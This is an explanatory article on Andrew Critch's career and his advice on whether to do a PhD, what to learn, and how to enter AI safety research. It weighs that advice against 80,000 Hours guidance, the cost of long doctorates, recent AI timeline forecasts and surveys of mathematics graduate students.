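# Andrew Critch's advice on PhDs and becoming an AI safety researcher

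## Who is Andrew Critch, and what did a career in AI safety look like in 2017?

Andrew Critch is a mathematician from Newfoundland, Canada, who studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2017 he moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Around the same time, he advised people who hoped to enter the field on whether to do a PhD, what to learn, and whether to work at a university.

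AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, whatever the effect on safety, and one of Critch's warnings to beginners is based on this difference. Much of the early interest in safety came from people worried about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Critch shares this worry. He expects AI to have a huge effect on the future of civilisation, and he thinks the extreme risks have been neglected because researchers are shy about discussing them.

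### A mathematician's route into AI safety

Critch earned a degree in pure mathematics at Memorial University of Newfoundland in 2006 and started a PhD in analytic geometry at the University of Toronto. He soon decided he preferred algebraic geometry, left Toronto with a master's degree in 2008 and started a new PhD at Berkeley. In autumn 2011 he switched from pure algebraic geometry to algebraic statistics because he had become fascinated by machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. His thesis, which he finished under Bernd Sturmfels in May 2013, applied algebraic geometry to causal inference and machine learning models.

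That is seven years of graduate study, with one restart and one change of subject, so on the inside of a doctorate he speaks from long experience. He knew less at first hand about getting into a machine learning programme in 2017. 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs*, a career review that appeared that June, reported record numbers of applications at many departments. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work.)

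While still a student, Critch co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on decision-making. He later argued for graduate school partly because doctoral students have the freedom to do such things. In September 2013 he took leave from a postdoc at the Mathematical Biosciences Institute in Columbus, Ohio, to build up the new organisation, and he did not go back. He moved to New York in April 2014 and worked as an algorithmic stock trader until 2015, when he returned to Berkeley and joined MIRI as a research fellow. This was a staff job, whereas people in the field now use "research fellowship" to mean a programme of weeks or months in which newcomers do a supervised research project.

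Critch joined CHAI in 2017 and worked there full time until 2021. He then cut back to about a day a week to run Encultured AI, a company he had co-founded.

By 2017, Critch had tried most of the options that a mathematically able graduate would be weighing. He had left the usual academic path and found a university post four years later, which is useful evidence for anyone who fears that they could never return. He had also held the kind of well-paid quantitative job that competes with research for such graduates. He had not worked at an AI company, so his knowledge of that route was second-hand.

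Still, Critch's career is only one example, and a successful one. Newcomers don't usually ask for advice from people who left a postdoc and never got back into research. Critch also had some stake in the supply of recruits, because he founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps research groups run their operations. In October 2017 the EA Newsletter, a bulletin of the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways to do good, listed openings there for a machine learning engineer, a project manager and an operations assistant.

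### What MIRI and CHAI worked on

MIRI treated AI safety as a mathematical problem. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an AI Impacts survey, described MIRI's 2014 technical agenda as focused and mostly unrelated to deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most recent progress in AI. The survey's author thanked Critch, among others, for comments or data. At MIRI, Critch worked on bounded computational reasoning and open-source game theory.

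Game theory normally assumes that players cannot look inside one another, but a computer program can read another program's source code before it makes a move. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program could play this game by using the other player's code to search for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, then cooperating if it finds one and defecting if it does not. Two such programs can end up cooperating, and a program that always defects gains nothing from either of them. Bounded reasoning adds the realistic condition that the search must stop after a limited amount of computation. The work bears on whether advanced AI systems with different owners could cooperate, and what would prevent them from doing so.

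By then MIRI had a second line of research, described in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a MIRI talk at a 2016 conference. The talk assumes that future systems will look in many ways like more powerful versions of present ones. Its central problem is how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out one or more large, useful tasks in the world.

CHAI is the group of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook. Russell worries that a very capable system might pursue a goal that differs from what people want, and the centre is best known for research on how a machine could learn human preferences, for instance from people's behaviour, instead of starting with a fixed objective. Critch continued his work on open-source game theory at CHAI and took up other subjects, including human–AI interaction and ways for several parties to own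 an AI system jointly. In 2020 the Future of Life Institute interviewed him about a paper he had written with David Krueger on existential safety. At the time, he thought existential risk was most likely to come from competition among many AI systems and the people behind them, and that industry had no natural incentive to deal with this danger.

The move therefore changed where Critch worked more than what he worked on. He gives the date of the move in his account of his career, but no reason for it. His stated interest in collaborating with students and faculty may hint at one, since a university centre had both.

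### A field of fewer than a hundred people

AI safety was a very small profession in 2017. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017), then director of research at 80,000 Hours, explained why the organization ranked AI safety among the most pressing problems of the time. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on it, that total spending for the year was about $9 million, and that the world spent more than 100 times as much on speeding AI up.

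AI Impacts estimated that spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Part of that growth came from higher salaries, as several researchers left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which paid far more.

Technical research jobs were scarcer than Wiblin's total of a hundred might imply. At the end of 2016 MIRI had the largest group, with seven research fellows. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them recently hired, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. The company figures came from hearsay about hiring, but even if they are somewhat off, the four best-known employers had perhaps a dozen technical safety researchers between them. The rest of Wiblin's hundred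 presumably worked on strategy, held academic grants or supported the researchers.

Yet employers complained of a shortage of people, and Wiblin described a surplus of funding and too few researchers to spend it on. The groups lacked people with the skills they wanted. In July 2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory with about 55 staff, had two people on its safety team and a third about to start. One of the two was Dario Amodei, who went on to lead the AI company Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said that plenty of people cared about safety and that the limiting factor was very strong machine learning talent. OpenAI did not lower its technical standards for applicants who wanted to work on safety.

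That kind of shortage did little to help beginners, because the groups had money for people who could already do original research but few senior researchers to train anyone else. AI Impacts saw the same gap from the funders' side and called for more principal investigators, the established academics who lead research groups, to work on safety problems drawn from current machine learning. According to the survey, funding might also drop sharply in 2018, when a round of academic grants was due to end. Someone starting a five-year doctorate could not know what jobs or funding would be available when they finished.

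People could also enter the field without waiting for a vacancy by doing independent research, which is done outside a university or company, usually on grants or savings. Wiblin gave the example of Paul Christiano, the other member of OpenAI's safety team, who had worked on learning theory and written about AI safety on his own before OpenAI offered him a job. Christiano had also been an outstanding mathematics student, so his case was encouraging mainly for people like him.

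### What 80,000 Hours was recommending

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours was already giving advice on this career in December 2015, when it published *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*. The organisation called a PhD a natural next step that people could sometimes skip. It judged fit for technical work by whether a person could realistically do well in a top-20 master's or doctoral programme in computer science or mathematics. It also warned of professional risk, because the wider academic world did not yet respect the subject. In August 2016 it added *AI safety syllabus*, a reading list for undergraduates by the machine learning researcher Jan Leike.

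By June 2017, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its recommendation. It considered machine learning one of the best PhD subjects for people with a quantitative background who wanted to do good, and thought a computer science PhD in another area was usually a worse choice. It reasoned that a machine learning PhD prepared people for safety work and gave them highly paid industry jobs to fall back on. Those jobs could also draw people away from safety work.

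When 80,000 Hours announced its new articles to the effective altruism community, one reader argued that if faster progress towards powerful AI is harmful, sending more people into machine learning could do more harm than good, even if they meant well. Another reader replied that one extra AI researcher makes a tiny difference to the pace of AI, while one extra safety researcher makes a large difference to such a small community. That is a fair answer for recruits who end up in safety, but it doesn't resolve the concern about those who take the fallback.

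The charity 80,000 Hours launched its podcast in the summer of 2017. Its host, Robert Wiblin, later explained that he had been interviewing experts for career articles, but turning the interviews into prose was so laborious that he began releasing the recordings instead. The first episode, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), came out on 6 June and featured a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute who worked on AI policy. Wiblin told Brundage that he often met bright people who wanted to work on the subject but could find hardly anyone hiring. Brundage advised them to apply widely and take work in adjacent areas until the field had more jobs. He expected that to happen because technical safety had just gone through the same change. About three years earlier, doubts about whether there would be any jobs had put off some graduate students,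 but now postdocs were being advertised and the leading laboratories had openings. He said an advanced degree would open up more jobs but take years, and he would not give everyone the same advice about doctorates.

Amodei's episode followed on 21 July and included more than half an hour on careers, according to 80,000 Hours' notes. He was blunter than Brundage. He told Wiblin that a young person who wanted to do machine learning should get a PhD in machine learning, and that he saw no particular case for doing one in another field, although his own was in physics and OpenAI employed people with no PhD.

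Amodei also distinguished his kind of safety work from MIRI's, which was based on mathematics and formal logic and required different training. He distrusted research without quick feedback from experiments because he thought people fool themselves too easily. He accepted that formal methods might become productive once researchers understood how they fitted with neural networks, and he urged even the mathematicians and philosophers in the field to learn as much machine learning as they could. A student choosing a degree in 2017 therefore also had to guess which kind of research would matter. Critch had trained as a mathematician and, from that year, held a post in a department of electrical engineering and computer sciences.

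The next item the site lists under technical safety research is *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin, 2018), from March 2018, which was partly a response to Amodei. No recording or transcript of a 2017 interview between Critch and 80,000 Hours appears to be publicly available, and the evidence for his advice is his own dated writing. The 80,000 Hours podcast guest index does not list him, but the charity was also questioning experts for its written guides, so it may have interviewed him in some other form.

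## Is a PhD worth the time, and how did Critch say to use one?

The best evidence of what Critch thought about doctorates is *Deliberate Grad School* (Critch, 2015), an essay from the year he joined MIRI. It responds to friends interested in rationality, effective altruism and existential risk, who often told him that graduate school was a waste of time for anyone who wanted to do good. They thought people would learn more through deliberate practice of the skills they needed, outside any institution.

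Critch did not think a PhD would by itself make anyone useful to the world. But he thought a self-driven student who spent the years deliberately acquiring skills and connections could make it a highly productive path, perhaps more so than many alternatives. He considered graduate school far from right for everyone, and said anyone undecided should first consider the most useful version of it that they could reliably make for themselves. This is hard to judge, because people can easily overestimate how much they would get done in five years with no boss and few deadlines.

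### What to do with the years

The first of Critch's eight pieces of advice was to find a flexible programme, and several of the others depend on it. He thought mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science gave students a great deal of free time, provided they could pass the qualifying exams without too much studying. American doctoral students usually have to pass these exams before going on to a thesis. Biology and chemistry could tie students to laboratory work that even clever students could not always speed up.

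He then told students to learn about high-impact topics. His favourite examples were AI safety and existential risk. Students who could not write their thesis on such a topic could choose a related, more popular one, which would still bring useful contacts, and study safety in their remaining time.

Critch also saw that time as a chance to get things done. He gave the example of his volunteer work for the Center for Applied Rationality, which he said he could never have done for weeks at a time while working at a startup or in a nine-to-five job. Alumni of the center's workshops later created the Future of Life Institute and secured $10 million from Elon Musk for AI safety research, more than the whole field spent in 2016 by AI Impacts' estimate. It is hard to say how much of that Critch's spare time made possible, because the alumni might have done the same without the workshops.

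Critch recommended teaching because friends are too kind an audience to practise on. Calculus students have no particular interest in their teacher, and he found that learning to win them over helped him later, when he had to explain unfamiliar arguments about AI to sceptical listeners. Running a seminar for other graduate students was practice for organising conferences. Several organisers of the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, where Musk made his donation, were graduate students.

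Critch also wanted students to make use of the people around them. During his mathematics PhD he regularly went to talks in cognitive science and neuroscience, and he drew on them at the Center for Applied Rationality. He learned from his adviser, Bernd Sturmfels, that he could finish a paper much faster by passing rough drafts back and forth with a co-author than by agonising over each revision alone.

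Critch's last piece of advice was to remember that a PhD need not lead to an academic career. A topic is often high-impact because it is important and neglected, but a neglected topic may not be fashionable enough to win a student a good postdoc, the temporary research job that usually follows a doctorate. Students who work only on what will get them such offers may miss the most valuable problems. Critch had given up his first-choice postdoc and gone into trading to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. He later thought he might have done more valuable work during his PhD if he had decided in advance not to do a typical postdoc. However, a student who follows this advice and later wants to be a professor may have a weaker record.

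### Who has the free time?

Critch also posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality, where readers challenged the first piece of advice. The commenter eli_sennesh, who had a master's-level education and knew many academics, had never seen anyone in a rigorous programme who had plenty of free time and could pass the exams without much study.

Other commenters on *Deliberate Grad School* described programmes that differed widely. A computer science student at Stanford said people there spent at most two weeks in total preparing for the exams. This student had a fellowship and could work on anything. A former student at Buffalo took four classes a semester for two years while teaching, then faced seven exams, two of them 24 hours long. Only two professors in that department had grants, and the average computer science PhD took eight years. The Buffalo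 student did some independent research anyway, but had to throw it out because no professor was interested enough to supervise it.

Students in the subjects Critch recommended could also face demanding requirements. One commenter called the mathematics exams at the University of California, Los Angeles "formidable". Another was in a statistics department that expected students to teach every semester except in their first and last years. This student had avoided about half of that teaching, and found that industry internships paid better than teaching and gave more research experience.

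eli_sennesh thought that prestigious departments could afford easy exams because they had no need to thin out their students. These are anecdotes from a handful of people, but they fit that explanation. The free time Critch described does exist, mostly in well-funded departments and for students with fellowships. He had been at Berkeley, and his remarks about access to experts assumed a top-ten American university. An applicant can at least find out about the exams, the teaching load and the professors' grants before accepting an offer.

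### The cost of eight years

Two years after Critch's essay, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (2017) made a more cautious case for applying. The organisation had been coaching people who were much more reluctant to apply than it thought justified, and worried that its earlier pessimism had discouraged readers.

Many of 80,000 Hours' reasons for applying were about keeping the option open. Someone who applied in November 2017 would not start until late 2018, and plans often change in a year. Professors write better references for students they still remember, and a gap of more than two or three years without relevant research can seriously harm an application. 80,000 Hours also thought that a growing number of the careers it recommended were much easier to pursue with a PhD, that donors had become more willing to fund PhD graduates, and that some readers underestimated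 their chances at top programmes. It also raised a concern that Critch had not, that untrained people who go straight to work on very hard problems can do harm through poor analysis or ill-considered projects.

The article still gave discouraging figures when it was updated in August 2018. American students took an average of 8.2 years to finish a PhD and were 33 on average when they did. In Britain, 57% of full-time students finished within five years, as of 2005. Between 41% and 78% of American students had finished after ten years, depending on the field, with computer and information science lowest. Some computing students presumably left their PhDs for good jobs, so the 41% completion rate makes failure look more common than it was.

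Academic jobs were scarcer still. Fewer than 15% of new American PhDs in science, engineering and health had a tenure-track post, the kind that can become permanent, within three years of graduating. 80,000 Hours estimated that 29% to 47% of graduates from the top quarter of universities would get such posts, compared with 4% or 5% of other graduates, based on the share of professors who had trained at leading institutions. Given those odds, Critch's advice not to count on staying in academia seems sensible for most students.

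80,000 Hours also tried to quantify the delay. It thought work on urgent problems was worth more now than later, and suggested a discount of 8% a year, so that a year of work done ten years from now counts for less than half as much as one done today. To make up for the delay at that rate, it said, a student who takes eight years over a PhD, finishes at 33 and retires at 70 would have to be more than twice as productive in each remaining year as someone who went straight to work.

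The result depends on how much of a career's value falls in the PhD years. Call that share *s*, and set the yearly output of a person without a PhD at 1. If a student produces *p* a year during the PhD and *m* a year afterwards, the two careers are equal when *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *m* = 1, which gives:

*m* = (1 − *s* × *p*) / (1 − *s*)

With a continuous 8% discount rate and a career from age 25 to 70, the first eight years hold about 49% of the total value. If the student produces nothing useful during the PhD (*p* = 0), later output must be about 1.9 times as high to break even, a little less than 80,000 Hours' figure.

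A shorter PhD needs a considerably smaller multiplier. The first five years hold about 34% of the value, so a five-year PhD needs a multiplier of only about 1.5. An eight-year PhD needs about the same if the student is half as productive throughout as someone already at work (*p* = 0.5).

80,000 Hours acknowledged that a very useful thesis could justify the time, but its model counts the years of study as a pure loss. Critch's advice matters most here because he wanted students to do valuable things during those years. By that standard, his own PhD years were far from a loss, since they led to a new organisation. The advice works less well for the student at Buffalo, whose *p* was close to zero for reasons that self-discipline could not fix.

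Nobody has measured *m* for AI safety researchers, and it would be hard to do because people who get into good programmes would probably have done well without them. The multiplier must also come from the training itself, so a higher salary or a better title alone does not count.

### What short AI forecasts do to the sum

In the model, a person's research stays useful until retirement. It may stop being useful sooner, either because AI systems take over the research or because the most important decisions about AI have already been made. If only the next ten years count, and count equally, a five-year PhD leaves five years of work, and the graduate must be twice as productive in them to break even. If only seven years count, two are left, and the graduate must be 3.5 times as productive.

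| PhD and period that counts | Multiplier if the PhD years produce nothing useful | Multiplier if the student is half as productive during the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years, career to 70, 8% discount | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Five years, career to 70, 8% discount | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Five years, next ten years only | 2 | 1.5 |
| Five years, next seven years only | 3.5 | 2.25 |

If the period is five years or less, no later improvement can repay the time, and only work done during the PhD counts.

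Some forecasters now expect a shorter period than that. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

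Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that most of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues tried various methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they are calling for one.

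Other forecasts leave far more time. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) in May that people should plan their careers with three scenarios in mind, ranging from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He thought not everyone needed to bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate has much less influence today than a senior official.

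A student who applies in December 2026 would normally start in September 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the PhD would begin at about the time its main purpose, training a human researcher, lost much of its value. But almost any other plan that takes years to produce results would fail too. A student who is unsure which forecast to believe should not plan only for the shortest. If someone gives even odds to a two-year window and to a full career with the 8% discount, a five-year PhD with no useful output needs a multiplier of about 1.7. That is not much above the original 1.5, because the short scenario contains only two years of work to lose.

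That calculation gives work done in those two years no extra weight. If work done just before a superhuman AI researcher arrives is worth several times more than usual, the case for starting immediately is much stronger. So the decision depends at least as much on what a particular person could contribute in the next two years as on the forecast date. A new graduate with no research experience may be able to contribute very little in that time.

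*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* takes a similar position in its title, but concedes that people who expect human-level AI soon tend to believe present methods will scale up to it, and that the most advanced systems are harder to study at a university. The post also treats personal fit as unusually important for a PhD, and calls it a mistake to start one before checking whether the job you want requires it.

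### The case for starting now, and the case against

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued that a doctorate is usually the best training for research leads, the people who come up with research ideas and decide what to do with the results. A beginner can take six months to test an idea, whereas an experienced mentor can often see at once whether it is promising. A student with a good adviser may get that kind of feedback every week. They estimated that becoming a research lead takes about five years, and said the path looks unattractive if transformative AI is less than five years away but much better if it is ten, which matches the arithmetic above.

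They did not recommend a PhD for most jobs in the field and warned that a typical programme does little to teach students whether their research matters for safety. One reader replied that many programmes teach bad methods, unclear writing and sometimes fraud. Gleave conceded much of this but thought even a student with a mediocre adviser learns useful habits, such as comparing results with a baseline and reporting confidence intervals. He often found these missing from safety research by people without such training.

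A former doctoral student in Germany argued against doing a PhD in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. The writer thinks that most academic papers on AI safety have no effect on the world, and that people outside the companies don't know which problems are urgent. Universities also lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that much of the work requires. Students have only some of the freedom Critch valued, since professors hire some students for a particular project and others have supervisors who reject most of their ideas.

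The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. The German student agreed that a PhD is a good way to learn to judge research ideas, and recommended one to some people who could not get a safety job. Both posts advised applicants to question a supervisor's current students before accepting an offer. The complaint about computing power applies mainly to experiments on large models, and much less to the theoretical subjects Critch favoured.

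They also differ from 80,000 Hours on quitting. 80,000 Hours called it a bad idea to start a PhD if you expect to drop out. The German student had planned from the start to reassess, and was glad to have left after doing so. A student who is really willing to leave risks losing a year or two rather than eight. But many find leaving hard, and the writer knew people who should have quit and hadn't.

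Applying to a PhD commits a person to much less than enrolling does. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, bilalchughtai (2024) recommended that junior safety researchers without firm plans apply, partly because safety jobs are so competitive. 80,000 Hours made the same argument in 2017. Short AI timelines hardly weaken it, because an application takes weeks and the applicant can turn down the offer.

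### Is mathematics still a good choice?

Critch listed mathematics first among flexible programmes, and it is the field where AI has most unsettled doctoral students. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of these, 69.9% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reported from the same survey that 9% thought they had become more likely to stay and 76% expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get.

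The survey spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues called it an informal temperature check. Almost all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, and opinion may have changed since. Doctoral students also face pressures besides AI. Powell (2026), in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, reported growing doubts among young American researchers about the value of a PhD, amid changes to funding and international student policy.

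The job figures matter less for a student following Critch's advice, because he recommended mathematics for the free time and told students not to plan their research around an academic career. A greater danger is that universities cut the funding that pays for that free time. One respondent feared that administrators would compare a $40,000 postdoc with $2,000 of AI use and choose the AI.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians will still be needed to understand, judge and explain what AI produces. They want departments to rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring when hiring and training people. A student who followed Critch's advice to teach calculus, run a seminar and attend other departments' talks would do well under such a system.

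Romero reported that 77% of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10% felt more motivated. These figures are more worrying for Critch's advice, because he recommended graduate school only to people who could motivate themselves, and that may be harder in a mathematics department in 2026 than it was when he was a student. One respondent was already considering a move into AI safety, but only if they were worried enough about existential risk and convinced they could make a difference.

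## What should a beginner learn, and when should they try to contribute?

Critch's most direct advice on this comes from an email to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who posted it on LessWrong on 12 May 2018 as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that Critch, who had been on leave to help launch CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, had accepted a post at Berkeley as CHAI's first research scientist.

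The email divides an early career into two steps. First, beginners should get into a good graduate school for AI research and learn whatever helps them understand AI safety. The gaps in one person's understanding may be different from the gaps in the field, so a project can be worth doing even if nobody else uses the results. Critch called this being in "consume" mode more than "produce" mode. He thought learning was enough to justify early work, and he warned beginners against telling themselves that the work might help with safety.

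Once beginners have learned enough to contribute, the second step is to work directly on safety, aim for results that other researchers find insightful, and begin to think about the social effects of those results. Critch did not say how many years the first step should take.

In the first step, Critch made an exception even for capabilities research, as long as very junior researchers were using general AI research to build their skills. He referred readers to his essay "Leveraging Academia" for more on this. While still at MIRI, he had also written *Interested in AI Alignment?*, which urged people to apply to Berkeley. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) He noted there that nobody had 30 years of experience in the subject, so it would not suit anyone who wanted to learn an established discipline from a master. That may be why he let students decide so much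 of what to learn.

### The fear of false reassurance

Critch wrote the email because he disliked the common career advice that people who care about safety should go into AI research so that they are around to help make AI safe. He mainly feared that these recruits would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their ordinary work was relevant to safety. Companies and university departments would then fill up with people who seemed to care, and everyone would assume that somebody was dealing with the problem. He worried less that the recruits would speed up AI a little, or that they would fail to change a company's culture and lose heart.

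Critch had seen this among scientists who cared about climate change. Some studied the roots of a fairly arbitrary species of tree and told themselves they were working on the climate. When he asked how the research might help, they said it seemed relevant somehow, or that X might help with Y, which might help with Z. Others seemed to have estimated their own chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere. Critch thought that was much better. Those scientists knew what success would do for the climate, even if the bacterium may sound like a long shot.

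Critch did not object to people studying tree roots. He thought society could reasonably pay for intellectual freedom, as long as nobody counted it as climate work. He based his claim that researchers often deceive themselves in this way on conversations, and he gave no figures.

Critch called the better scientists' reasoning a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess. He did not work one out for AI safety, but *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by a former student in Germany, lists several reasons why papers have no effect, which can serve as the parts. The problem may not matter in practice, the research may fail, the paper may not reach the right people, or they may ignore it. A student might put the chance that the problem matters at 1 in 2, that the method works at 1 in 3, that the right people read the paper at 1 in 3, and that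 they act on it at 1 in 4. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 72 chance that the paper makes a difference.

For an important enough problem, that could be well worth a year's work. The student can also use the calculation to decide what to find out next, for instance by asking engineers at an AI company whether they would use the method. But people can rationalise with numbers as easily as with words. Doubling all four guesses makes the answer 16 times as high, and an enthusiast might find each new guess plausible. It is safer to have a sceptical colleague question the estimate, as Critch did with the scientists he knew.

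### Different advice for advisers and for individuals

Critch stressed that this warning was for people who give career advice. He said he did not want to discourage someone worried about AI and considering a research career from doing capabilities research. General advice to "do AI yourself" is different because it suggests to everyone who hears it that working in AI is already a contribution, and those who follow it then have a reason to defend that idea. A student who joins a capabilities group to learn, and says so, doesn't give anyone that false reassurance.

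He also thought the general advice could worsen competition between AI developers. People who believe that having a good person nearby makes a technology safer may start new AI projects elsewhere so that they can be near those too.

The exception is for people who are still learning. It is much harder to apply to an engineer who has spent ten years at an AI company and still calls the job preparation for safety work.

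Students have probably become more tempted to stretch the word "safety" since 2018, because they have more to gain from presenting ordinary work as safety research now that the subject is popular. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalled that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, described safety as a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

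### Can people learn research without producing it?

One commenter on the email objected to "consume" mode because people who spend their early years absorbing knowledge get no practice at producing research and don't find out whether it suits them. The commenter had known students who were extremely good at taking in material but were completely lost when they had to tackle a problem nobody had written about.

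Critch had already accepted most of this. His first step begins "Learn by doing", and he said beginners could learn by producing things of little value to anyone else. But he said little about feedback. Students need to find out whether their results are correct and whether other people find them convincing, and someone who works only to satisfy their own curiosity can avoid doing so.

His advice to doctoral students in mathematics, *From math grad school to AI alignment*, is more helpful. He wrote it at CHAI, where more people were asking for mentoring than he and his colleagues could take on. He told students to first learn the basic arguments about existential risk from a short article by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, then read three to ten papers that interested them from CHAI's bibliography. Next, they should either publish something, on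 any subject, at a leading AI conference, or develop and write up their own technical ideas for controlling superintelligent AI. If the writing impressed people at CHAI, MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, it was a good time to ask for a visit. This gives students an outside check on whether they are ready to contribute.

It is harder for students to know which gaps in their understanding matter. *notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline* suggests that people can learn mathematics, computer science and philosophy at a university or on their own, but need a community to understand the actual problem. It recommends that beginners study textbooks and papers, and also develop a threat model (an account of how AI could cause a disaster) and a theory of change (an explanation of how their work would help prevent it). A senior researcher had told the writer that the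 two together were almost enough for a real understanding of the problem, but thought people could develop that understanding only through one-to-one mentoring. This was bad news for the writer, who had been doing weekly exercises with peers. If the researcher is right, a student could follow Critch's first step diligently and still spend years filling the wrong gaps.

### Where does capabilities research end and safety begin?

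Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of research are as separate as Critch made them sound, citing data-efficient learning, which means getting a model to learn from fewer examples. This is a mainstream research topic, and the commenter knew of no safety agenda that included it. But a machine that learns human values from examples might need an enormous number of them, and developers racing one another might cut corners when collecting them. A very efficient learner could infer what someone wants from only a few. The commenter saw arguments on both sides and was unsure whether safety researchers should work on it.

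The same commenter thought much existing safety work would not last because it consisted of building prototypes with current techniques or looking for flaws in current systems. The commenter compared this work to the industry that grew up around attacking and repairing a well-known weakness in how the programming language C stores text. In the 1980s, someone who wanted secure computers might have achieved more by promoting a different language. Similarly, the commenter thought safety researchers should work out which capabilities a safe AI would need and an unsafe one would not, and then advance those. Another commenter replied that researchers were still looking for any approach that might work, so it was too early to choose one to promote.

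The discussion then turned to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people may not notice the change, but a model misclassifies them. Protecting a model against them counts as safety research, while reducing its ordinary errors counts as capabilities research. One commenter cited *Adversarial Spheres*, a 2017 paper by Gilmer and colleagues on models that classify points on spheres in *d* dimensions. They proved that if a model misclassifies even a small constant fraction of a sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√*d*. A hundredfold increase in dimensions therefore makes this limit ten times smaller. Images have thousands of dimensions, so if they behave like the spheres, a model with even a few errors will be easy to fool, and making it safer means making it more accurate. The commenter who had raised data efficiency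 suspected that on other data the result would depend on the shape of the errors, since many tiny patches of error lie closer to a typical input than a few large ones.

This is a problem for Critch's claim that standing near a dangerous technology doesn't help unless you are doing technical safety research, because the claim assumes that people can recognise such research. His test does not need a clear boundary, since someone working on data efficiency can estimate how likely the work is to make AI safer, whatever it is called. But an unclear boundary also makes it easier to deceive yourself. For example, "Better learning might help with values, which might help with safety" sounds a lot like the excuses Critch heard about tree roots.

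One commenter suggested there is a case for tolerating researchers who are not strategic about their careers. Suppose 20% of the people in a field make 80% of the important advances, and the same pattern holds within that 20%. Then 4% of researchers, the ones who choose their work strategically, make 64% of the advances. The other 96% still make 36%, so it may be best to let the field grow and accept that most people will not be strategic. These percentages are guesses, and they measure only the benefits. They leave out the harm Critch worried about, which is that the other 96% make it look as if far more people are working on the problem than really are.

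### Mathematics, programming and a first paper

80,000 Hours gave more detailed advice on what to study in its June 2017 review of machine learning PhDs. It said applicants should at least have covered probability and statistics, multivariable calculus and linear algebra, and had to show that they could program unless they planned purely theoretical work. But it said admission depended almost entirely on evidence that they could do good research. It recommended one or two publications before the end of a degree, and thought it was worth delaying graduation to complete a paper. Grades mattered much less, and an American grade-point average above about 3.6 added little. 80,000 Hours based this advice on online guides and conversations with several people who had done or were doing such PhDs, and called its investigation shallow.

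Jan Leike, who was then on DeepMind's safety team, gave Wiblin similar advice in March 2018. He thought the perfect undergraduate degree combined computer science and mathematics. He advised students to choose harder courses over easier ones, and mathematics courses over applied ones, even if the mathematics seemed unrelated to their plans. He said theorists had to be extremely good at mathematics, while people who ran experiments needed the basics, such as knowing what an eigenvector is, and rarely had to prove theorems. He also advised students to try to publish at least one paper before finishing a master's degree.

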